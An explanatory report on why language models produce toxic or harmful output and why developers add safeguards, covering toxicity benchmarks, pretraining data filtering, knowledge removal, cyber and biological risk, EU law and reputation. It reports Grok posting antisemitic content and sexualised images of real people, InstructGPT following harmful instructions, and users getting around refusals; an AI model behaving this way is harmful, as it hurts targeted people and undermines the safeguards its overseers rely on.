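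Another possible cause is the new version of Grok that xAI released on July 4, only three days before the update it blamed. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked whether tests before the July 4 release had shown any sign of antisemitism. They asked the same about a May 14 update, after which Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI had blamed that incident on an "unauthorized modification" and promised new checks on changes to Grok's prompts.

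xAI's first remedy was quicker than retraining. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, which describes a deployment filter on the answers. Cleaning the pretraining corpus would have been slow, and it would have done nothing about hateful posts that users were still adding to the thread.

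### Base models and chat models in recent tests

The 2020 figures describe models that are now long out of date. For a newer comparison, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested seven open-weight models on a smaller set of toxic and harmless openings. Two of the base models had a counterpart that the developer had trained to follow instructions. The table gives the paper's "toxicity probability" for these pairs, in percent:

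| Model | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 2.6 | 62.8 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7 | 99.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 4.7 | 79.3 |

The paper describes this measure as an average toxicity score, which can't be right. For Llama's base model on toxic openings, the average of the highest scores is 0.84, and an average over all the scores couldn't be higher than that. The percentages look more like the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. They are useful for comparing the models with each other, but not for showing that base models have improved since GPT-2, because Perspective has changed. When *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* rescored the original continuations from 2020, they received lower toxicity scores.

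Within each pair, post-training cut the figure for harmless openings to about an eighth for Llama and just over a fifth for Mistral. It did much less for toxic openings, where both instruction-trained models still produced toxic text most of the time. In one example of this partial effect from the paper, the continuation completes an obscene insult and then adds a refusal to engage with that kind of language.

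Other tests give higher or lower figures, depending on the prompts and how toxicity is measured. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, as a stress test. Between 34 and 40 percent of the responses from four instruction-trained models were toxic. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reported average toxicity scores on requests designed to get around a model's training. Most models had fairly low averages, and open-weight models did about as well as proprietary ones. The two results are compatible. A refusal is polite and scores close to zero, so a model that usually refuses can have a low average and still produce some very abusive answers.

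Researchers now vary the instructions as well as the model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tests models with 1,200 toxic openings and three system prompts. One prompt just tells the model to continue the text, another tells it to produce toxic content, and the third forbids toxic content even if the user asks for it. The test can therefore compare models that write out their reasoning before answering with ordinary instruction-trained ones, and show how different instructions affect the same model.

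On this evidence, base models still readily reproduce abuse, and instruction-trained models seldom do after a harmless opening but often do after an abusive one. The two 2026 papers with results for named models cover open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, most of them small, so their percentages may not hold for the largest current systems. Progress will also be harder to track once Perspective closes, because nobody will be able to score new models on the same scale.

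## Why not remove the toxic text before training?

Developers already remove some toxic text before pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) report that most leading developers use basic data filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI and Google among others. Those companies also train their models to refuse. In the experiments so far, filtering has reduced toxic output without eliminating it, and strong filters have removed a lot of harmless text. There is also some evidence that a heavily filtered model is harder to correct later.

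### Kinds of filter

The cheapest method is to block web addresses. A developer keeps a list of sites known for abuse or pornography and skips every page on them. This loses the harmless pages on those sites and misses abuse everywhere else. A word list, like the one behind C4, looks at the text itself but ignores who is using a word and why. Most pretraining relies on simple filters like these, and they remove only a small amount of harmful content, as Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*

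A classifier scores each document for toxicity, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. A lower threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tried five thresholds from 0.3 to 0.95 in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*.

Quality filters cannot replace toxicity filters. They usually keep pages that resemble a reference collection such as Wikipedia or published books, and books contain a lot of text that Perspective rates as toxic. Longpre and colleagues found that the more toxic documents in their corpora had higher text quality than the less toxic ones, and that quality filtering made models generate more toxic text. They also listed 17 well-known models or model families from before mid-2023. Developers had filtered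 the training data for quality in all 17 cases but for toxicity in only four.

Token-level filtering is the newest method. The filters described so far keep or drop a whole document (or, in some corpora, a whole passage), but a harmful phrase often sits in an otherwise useful page. Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to judge every token in its context, then tried two ways of handling the tokens it flagged. Loss masking keeps them in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a placeholder. Such a filter could in principle cut an insult from a forum thread and keep the moderator's reply, but Rathi and Radford tested it on medical text, not on abuse.

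### Filtering C4 at three strengths

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the most thorough tests of filtering for toxicity. The DeepMind team pretrained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then pretrained the same design for the same number of steps on three filtered versions of C4, which left out documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. For comparison, the team also filtered the output of the model trained on all of C4. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the filter returned the first one that a separate classifier rated as very unlikely to be toxic, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed.

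The figures below come from the RealToxicityPrompts test, so they again give the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25:

| Model | Documents kept | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered C4 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
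| Unfiltered C4, output filter | 100% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Threshold 0.05, output filter | 22% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Each stricter threshold lowered the figures for both harmless and toxic openings. The GPT-2 experiment had found an effect in the same direction, but after further training. These models were never trained on the removed documents, so their results are better evidence that toxic training text raises toxic output.

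The table also shows that a model can still write toxic text after the toxic documents are removed from its training data. Perspective scored only 0.6 percent of C4's documents at 0.5 or more, and the mildest filter removed all of them. The model trained on the remaining text still wrote something toxic for 63 percent of toxic openings. Stricter filters could improve on this only by removing text that Perspective rated as probably harmless. The strictest filter removed about 130 documents for each one that had scored 0.5 or more.

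Some real abuse probably stayed in the corpus, since Perspective misses a good deal. But a model can also learn insulting words from novels, news reports and arguments about bad language, and then use them when an opening prompts it to. The comparison with GPT-2 fits this explanation. C4 has about a seventh of WebText's share of toxic documents, and with no opening the C4 model's result was about half of GPT-2's (0.16 against 0.33). After toxic openings the two models did equally badly. The models also differ in design, so this is only suggestive, but a cleaner corpus seems to improve a model's default style more than its response to abuse.

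Filtering the unfiltered model's output beat even the strictest training filter in all three columns. If anything, the comparison favoured the training filters, because Perspective was used both to select their training text and to grade the results, while the output filter used a different classifier. But output filtering may need four attempts for every answer, and it leaves the model unchanged, so anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter. Combining the two methods also worked well, bringing the figure for toxic openings down to 0.08.

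Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. The raters agreed with Perspective that the filtered models were less toxic on average. But after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective rated as probably toxic seemed harmless to the raters. Nearly a third of the strictest model's continuations with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The 0.41 figure therefore probably overstates how toxic that model still was.

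### What a filter removes besides abuse

Welbl and colleagues measured the damage to the model's general ability using the same penalty as in pretraining, the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a text. This average is called the loss, and lower is better. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.90 on the most toxic ones. This means the model gave the actual next token about 16 percent less probability on the least toxic text and about 59 percent less on the most toxic text.

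Filtering out abuse is meant to make a model worse at predicting abuse, but it also makes the model worse at predicting harmless text. Overall, the strictly filtered model predicted about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. Some of the decline may be due to the smaller corpus rather than the missing abuse. The decline was hard to see in short texts, where raters found the filtered models' continuations almost as grammatical and coherent as those of unfiltered models.

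Filtering also hurt the model's predictions more for text about or by some groups than others. The model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well before filtering (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but did worse on the sentences about women afterward. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The unfiltered model was already worse at tweets in African American English than at tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. One reason is that Perspective gives higher toxicity scores to African American English. Another may be that only 0.07 percent of C4's documents were in that dialect to begin with.

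Output filtering raised the loss by a small and similar amount for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13. But Welbl and colleagues point out that loss is a poor way to detect bias in an output filter. If the filter lets a text of *n* tokens through with a probability of at least *ε*, it can't raise the loss on that text by more than −(ln *ε*)/*n* per token. A biased filter could block a 100-token passage about a woman 99 times in 100 and still raise the loss on it by no more than 0.046 per token. So the smaller figures for output filtering don't show that it treats groups equally.

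#### Whose text the filters flag

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues suggests that this problem persists. It also found that, among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the list of sexual words flagged 61.4 percent of those about women and 47.3 percent of those about men. The list flagged 99.3 percent of those that mention Central Americans, while two classifiers flagged 8.1 and 0.4 percent of the same sentences. With a rate that high, many of these sentences probably came from sexual pages, and the list may have flagged them for their sexual words alone. Either way, a developer who uses the list removes nearly all of this text. A better remedy might be to find more ordinary text about Central Americans.

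Stranisci and colleagues also tested three guardrails, models used as deployment filters. All three flagged sentences about transgender people roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. Two of them also agreed fairly well with the list of sexual words, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who uses both kinds of safeguard may therefore filter the same text out of both the corpus and the conversation.

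The students who read 500 of the sentences explained some of their decisions. They wanted to keep 76 sentences because these gave practical information, and another 54 because these expressed political views. One classifier had flagged a sentence from the first group, which described how people examine a wart. The students also marked 41 sentences for removal because these presented sex workers as a commodity, and all four training filters had missed one of them. A filter can therefore be too strict and too lenient at once, and changing its threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

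### Can a model recognise abuse that it has never read?

An assistant needs to recognize abuse as well as avoid writing it. For example, a moderator may ask it whether a post breaks the rules. Longpre and colleagues studied both abilities by pretraining 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. They then trained each model further on the same examples for each task, so that differences in the results would come from pretraining. Removing toxic documents led to less toxic output but worse general performance. Some tasks benefited from the reverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents.

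The filtered models were also worse at identifying toxic text, according to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which starts from that result. Welbl and colleagues had seen a smaller sign of the same thing. A toxicity detector trained on the internal activity of their unfiltered model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the strictly filtered one.

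Li and colleagues asked whether this weakness matters in post-training. They pretrained a series of models based on Olmo-1B, an open design with about a billion parameters. Every model got the same amount of ordinary text from C4. They added different amounts of 4chan text, so that it made up between 0 and 25 percent of the corpus, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models for each mixture to reduce the effect of chance.

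They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was simply an instruction in the prompt. Another was supervised fine-tuning, and a third was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The last was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Perspective rated the results on 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan text, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is less toxic:

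| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

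Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the C4 model, as expected from the earlier experiments. With any of the treatments, it was less toxic. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after preference training, which barely changed the C4 model's ToxiGen score but cut the 4chan model's by almost half. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10 percent 4chan text and rose at higher percentages.

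#### Why might reading abuse help?

Li and colleagues propose that training on more toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores many of them along overlapping directions. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept, max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, where each *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length one. This is 0 if the concept overlaps with no other and 1 if it shares its direction completely with another. If toxicity overlaps with, say, informality, pushing a model away from toxicity also makes its writing more formal.

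They first tested the idea on a tiny network with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as they became more common. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of each of the language models' attention heads (small units that pass information between tokens). The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25 percent 4chan text than in the C4 model. The average gain was small, but the model with 4chan text also had more heads whose classifiers were highly accurate, which matters because steering acts on only the 30 best heads.

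The explanation fits steering well, because steering pushes directly along these directions. It is less directly linked to preference training, which changes the weights. The good result from preference training is consistent with a clearer representation of toxicity, but does not show that the clearer representation caused it.

#### How far does the result reach?

Strong steering made the models' predictions considerably worse. In the model with 4chan text, it raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, so the actual next token got about 46 percent less probability. That model's impressive 2.6 on ToxiGen therefore came with much worse writing. Weak steering is a fairer test because it raised the loss only to 2.65, and with it the model scored 16.3 on ToxiGen. The C4 model reached only 19.8, which is worse, and needed strong steering and a loss of 2.88 to do so. On RealToxicityPrompts,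 medium steering let the C4 model almost match the other model (20.4 against 20.1) at a loss of 2.72. Preference training gives the cleanest comparison, because the two models had nearly the same loss afterwards (2.71 and 2.73).

The experiment is also small. The models were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Beam's developers used, and larger models might learn to represent toxicity clearly from much less abusive text. Li and colleagues scored the answers only with Perspective, which has the faults already described. They say their work settles whether to filter toxic text. That claim is too strong for models of this size, but they also advise developers to find out by experiment how much toxic text to include.

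Their best mixture was 10 percent 4chan text. If the text they sampled is as toxic as the published collection it came from, where 37 percent of posts are toxic, the whole corpus would be roughly 4 percent toxic, about the same as WebText. So the result gives developers little reason to seek out abusive text. It is better evidence against removing nearly all of it, at least if the model will go through post-training.

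### Rewriting harmful text, and when to start

Instead of removing harmful text, a developer can keep it and teach the model that it is harmful, for example by labeling it. Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed adding a note about toxicity to the training text and later asking the model for non-toxic text. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the two versions of this method scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, far below the untreated C4 model, but did barely better than that model on RealToxicityPrompts.

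Sam and colleagues used a broader set of methods. They had a language model rewrite harmful documents to keep the useful facts and explain the danger. It turned the most harmful ones into conversations in which someone makes a request and is refused. In some versions, they also scattered a special marker through harmful text so that the model being trained would learn to predict the marker when the content was harmful. A safer method of generating answers could then drop any draft in which the marker became likely.

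They wanted to know when in pretraining to introduce this material. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added the safety material, which they did at the beginning, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. The last model represents thorough data filtering, because it saw only safe text. Unlike the toxicity experiments, the tests measured how often the models went along with harmful requests.

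With ordinary sampling, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe base model. The safest were those that got the safety material after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, and they were still the safest after instruction training. When the researchers used the marker to reject drafts, introducing the safety material at the start of pretraining worked best. Introducing it early also made it easier to distinguish safe text from harmful text using the model's internal activity, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation.

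Adding safety material didn't reduce general ability. The model trained with it from the start averaged 37.2 percent on seven standard tests, compared with 36.1 percent for the model trained only on safe text. Models given the material earlier also answered harmless requests slightly more often under ordinary sampling. These differences are small, and the rewritten text may simply be good training material.

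The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing harmful text. The model trained only on safe text saw less harmful material, but it also saw no examples of refusals during pretraining, which may be what made it less safe. The effect of timing is also hard to isolate, because a model that starts on the safety material earlier sees more of it. Sam and colleagues reply that more material didn't consistently produce safer models, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. Filtering alone seems to be a weak way to teach a model how to respond to harmful requests. The best time to introduce the safety material is much less certain, because it changed with the method used to generate answers.

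Reflection AI used both data filtering and refusal training for Beam. The company says Beam declined or redirected harmful requests at a higher rate than the other leading open-weight models it compared. That rate reflects everything the company did, so it can't show how much the filtering contributed.

### Will larger developers stop filtering?

Filtering also discards text, a growing concern for developers who have more computing power than good data. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether large models need filtered data. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five standard quality filters, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data for as many passes as were useful.

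The smallest models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered sample than with text from any of the five filters, provided they were trained for long enough. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model even became slightly better at predicting normal text. They suggest that a large enough network can handle bad data in parts that don't interfere with the rest, while a small one lacks the capacity to do this.

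Mohri and colleagues estimate from further experiments, with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, that the full 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would outperform a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. The prediction could be far off because it extrapolates from samples about 24,000 times smaller than the full collection. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is limited.

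More importantly, they measured prediction, not toxicity. Their filters remove foreign-language pages, repetition and poor writing, so a fluent hateful article could pass all of them. They expect a model to suffer from text that gives a wrong continuation in a normal context, such as many statements that Copenhagen is the capital of France. This may even apply to abuse, since an abusive reply to an ordinary sentence is a bad continuation in much the same way, and a larger model will learn it more accurately.

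If developers relax their quality filters, models won't necessarily become more toxic, because Longpre and colleagues found more toxic output with such filters than without them. But developers will have more reason to keep text and less reason to use strict toxicity filters such as Welbl and colleagues'. They would then have to rely more on steps taken after pretraining.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

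Some of the strongest results for data filtering concern dangerous knowledge rather than abusive language. A developer may want a model that can't explain how to make a biological weapon, no matter who asks or how. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model, and people sometimes get around the refusals. If the model never learns the information, there is much less for them to extract. Rathi and Radford cite two 2025 studies in which document filters reduced models' knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

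Their own experiment used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping everything else, including biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens harmed biology knowledge less than filtering whole documents. Token filtering can remove a sentence about salmonella from an article on growing vegetables and leave the rest. It also finds fragments that a document filter would overlook. Models can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from short quotations in English pages.

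Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, while their results in other sciences and the humanities hardly changed. Rathi and Radford found that large models can't make up for missing text on a specialised subject. This is compatible with Mohri and colleagues' finding that large models can do without filtering, because that finding applies when the aim is to predict ordinary text.

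The two kinds of filtering also affect later training differently. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer general ones. The model with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more general questions. Li and colleagues' results might have suggested the opposite. The model with document filtering, however, learned the distinction badly and refused general questions almost as often as medical ones.

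Rathi and Radford think the task was easy because the model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If a model has never been trained on text about catheters, the word itself can serve as a signal to decline. Abuse has few such signals, because most insults use common words and many of the rest will also have appeared in harmless sentences in the training data. The model's response therefore has to depend on how somebody is using the words.

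Their last test supports this. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. They could therefore learn to refuse a whole subject, but not to refuse some questions within it and answer others. That may be acceptable for nerve agents, where a developer can leave out most of the detail. It would be a poor result for abusive language, because an assistant that refuses to write a slur still has to explain it to a moderator.

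## What other reasons do developers have for adding safeguards?

If a developer removed every abusive sentence from a corpus and nothing else, the model would probably write politely by default. But people would still ask it for harmful things, and many of those requests have nothing to do with rude language. No one has tested a model trained on perfectly polite text. In the nearest experiment, by Sam and colleagues, the base model trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests more often than the others.

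### Models that do as they are told

OpenAI's InstructGPT provides early evidence that obedience is a problem in itself. It is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, using example answers and rankings written by people. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company's researchers gave both models openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. They varied the instruction that came with the opening:

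| Instruction | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Be safe and respectful | Less toxic |
| None | About the same |
| Produce something toxic | Much more toxic |

People also rated the output for 1,729 of the openings, and their ratings confirmed the first two results. The researchers chose openings evenly across the toxicity scale, which inflates the absolute scores but shouldn't affect the comparison much.

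InstructGPT started from GPT-3's weights, so both models had learned from the same web text. The extra toxicity under the third instruction must therefore have come from the later training, which made the model better at doing what people asked. The web text still matters, because GPT-3 must have learned insults from it, though not necessarily from abusive pages.

This result came partly from OpenAI's instructions to its labelers, the contractors who wrote and ranked answers. The company told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The researchers said that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even if that could cause real harm. They had not trained it to refuse because the harm depends on how the output is used. Someone may want toxic sentences to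 train a toxicity detector, for example. The researchers planned to try refusals in later versions to address the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions, rather than to correct for toxic text in its training data.

Telling InstructGPT to be respectful didn't make it less biased either. The researchers used pairs of sentences that can reveal a bias, and measured the entropy of the relative probabilities the model gave the two sentences. The entropy is 1 bit if both are equally likely and about 0.47 bits if one is nine times as likely as the other. The instruction lowered the entropy, which counts as more bias. However, the measure treats any large difference in probability as bias, even one that goes against a stereotype, and the researchers suspected that the model had just become more certain in general.

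### Help with cyberattacks

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It contains no insults, so a classifier built to detect rude comments is unlikely to flag it. A model can learn to write exploits from ordinary source code and descriptions of past flaws, which also make it useful to programmers.

Anthropic gives this danger as a main reason for the filters on Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the same underlying model powers Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from the general public because it was so good at hacking. In one of the company's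 tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

That is a single test, and the company that ran it also sells the model. The flaw was already public, so the model may have had a description to work from, and careful administrators could have installed a fix. Still, many computers stay unpatched for a while after a flaw becomes public, so an attacker who can write an exploit sooner has more computers to attack.

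Defenders also want exploits, to test their own systems, so the right answer to a request often depends on who is asking. Changing the training text cannot settle that, so developers check users. Axios reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

### Help with biological and chemical weapons

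Instructions for growing a pathogen can be dangerous even if they are politely worded. Fable 5's filters cover certain questions about biology and chemistry as well as hacking. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, summarises the risks in Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and known dangers). Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 can't replace human expertise in developing biological or chemical weapons, but finds it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop them. The safeguards are therefore a precaution against a risk that Anthropic hasn't been able to rule out.

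Direct evidence is scarce. One randomised trial tested whether models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices with laboratory work, and it found no significant difference on its main endpoint. This counts against the idea that chatbots could already turn beginners into capable biologists. But a trial of that size can easily miss a real effect. Assuming an even split of participants and a 10 percent success rate without a model, the success rate with a model would have to be about 28 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The result also doesn't cover trained biologists, who may get more out of a model, or the stronger models that came later.

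So the argument for these safeguards rests mostly on how bad the outcome could be. Blocking a type of request makes sense if *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that an answer contributes to an attack, *H* is the damage an attack would do, and *c* is the harm done by turning away everyone with a legitimate question. If *H* is a large number of deaths, even a very small *p* is enough. But this reasoning can justify almost any restriction if nobody measures *p*, and the one trial suggests that *p* was low for novices using mid-2025 models. Better trials with current models would greatly help both developers and the biologists whose questions they block.

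### Harm to people in distress

A person in crisis may write politely and want only agreement. In 2022, OpenAI's labelers recorded whether an answer gave harmful advice, and whether it encouraged or failed to discourage violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm. A friendly, neutral answer could therefore be a serious failure if it did not discourage such harm.

The labelers found such answers too rarely to show a significant difference between the models. This is weak reassurance about public chat products, because the requests came from customers experimenting with OpenAI's service for developers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. People in crisis were probably much less common among them than among the users of a popular chatbot.

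InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false assumptions in the questions it was given. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the benefits. In these conversations, a similar answer to someone who believes that starvation is healthy could do real harm.

Training text may contribute to this problem, since self-harm and extreme dieting were the largest toxic category in Mendu and colleagues' audit of FineWeb. Removing those pages could make a model less likely to recommend a starvation diet, but it wouldn't teach the model to notice that a user needs help. A flat refusal may not help that user either, so a developer has to train the model how to respond as well as what to decline.

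### Legal duties

European Union law now gives developers a reason to add some safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

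The ban obviously applies to a company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs. It can also apply to the provider of a general image generator, if all of the following are true:

- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get the banned material from the system.
- They can do so without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

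The lawmakers list refusal training and content filters among the measures a provider could use, along with data cleaning and abuse detection. Measures are adequate, in their view, if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider may therefore have to keep improving its safeguards as other companies improve theirs. For downloadable systems, the duty to correct misuse depends partly on how the provider released them.

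Cleaning the training data can't satisfy this law by itself, because whether an image is legal can depend on consent. A realistic nude image of an adult may be lawful if the person agreed to it and illegal if they didn't, even though the image looks the same. A developer could try to remove all nudity from the training data, but the lawmakers wanted to leave room for medical uses and consensual images. They also stated that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical ability to make such material, which leaves developers to control how people use that ability.

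Lawmakers justified the ban by citing the harm to the people depicted. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, a lead negotiator, says the apps have "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" real people, overwhelmingly women. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, argues that removing images after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

The law came about quickly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, and that the Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays reporting by Politico, traces the ban to international outrage after Grok briefly let people make sexualised images of real people. One image showed Sweden's deputy prime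 minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The final law might not cover that image, because it exempts partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity.

Enforcement has started slowly. On the first day, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators they need, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. But those websites exist to make the banned images, so they are a poor guide to how a large developer will behave, because a well-known company with a lot of European revenue has far more to lose.

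Image generators need safeguards because of the law, even if they are trained on tasteful photographs. But the law doesn't explain why a chatbot refuses to write an insult, since neither ban covers rude text.

### Commercial reputation

A business that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want it to insult customers, whether or not the insult does lasting harm. In 2022, OpenAI had labelers judge whether each answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, and InstructGPT did clearly better than GPT-3. Sexual content, violent content and denigration of protected groups were each too rare in customers' requests to show a difference between the models. Offensive answers were thus a small part of what OpenAI's customers saw even before refusal training, but one can be enough for an embarrassing headline. Microsoft had to apologise publicly for its chatbot Tay, and xAI had to take Grok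 offline.

A company with an offensive model can also retrain its behaviour for far less money than it would spend on pretraining a new model on cleaner text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work. Turning the largest model into InstructGPT took about 65 more, less than 2 percent of that. This figure leaves out the labelers' pay and the experimental runs, and the training taught the model to follow instructions rather than to refuse.

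Commercial pressure also discourages safeguards. OpenAI's researchers worried about what they called an "alignment tax", the ability a model loses when its developer trains it to behave well. If the loss is large, customers may prefer a more capable model without the training. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining text back into its later training. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has reason to avoid both offensive answers and useless ones.

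### From offensive language to dangerous capability

Developers' published statements show how their worries have changed. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives "malicious applications" as the reason. A blog post, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), quotes the company's fuller explanation, which was that people might use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI*, a forum discussion from the same period, repeats OpenAI's list of specific misuses. The table sets that list beside the main harms in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, and the later documents:

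| Year | Model | Harms the developer named |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Deliberate misuse; bias, fairness and representation |
| 2022 | GPT-3, before instruction training | Untruthful or toxic output, and output that reflects harmful sentiments |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry; distillation; building advanced AI |

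The common web-text explanation fits the 2022 entry best. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed the bad output partly to GPT-3's training, in which it learned to predict the next word in a large dataset. This gives the web-text explanation some support from a developer, but only for certain harms and only as part of the cause.

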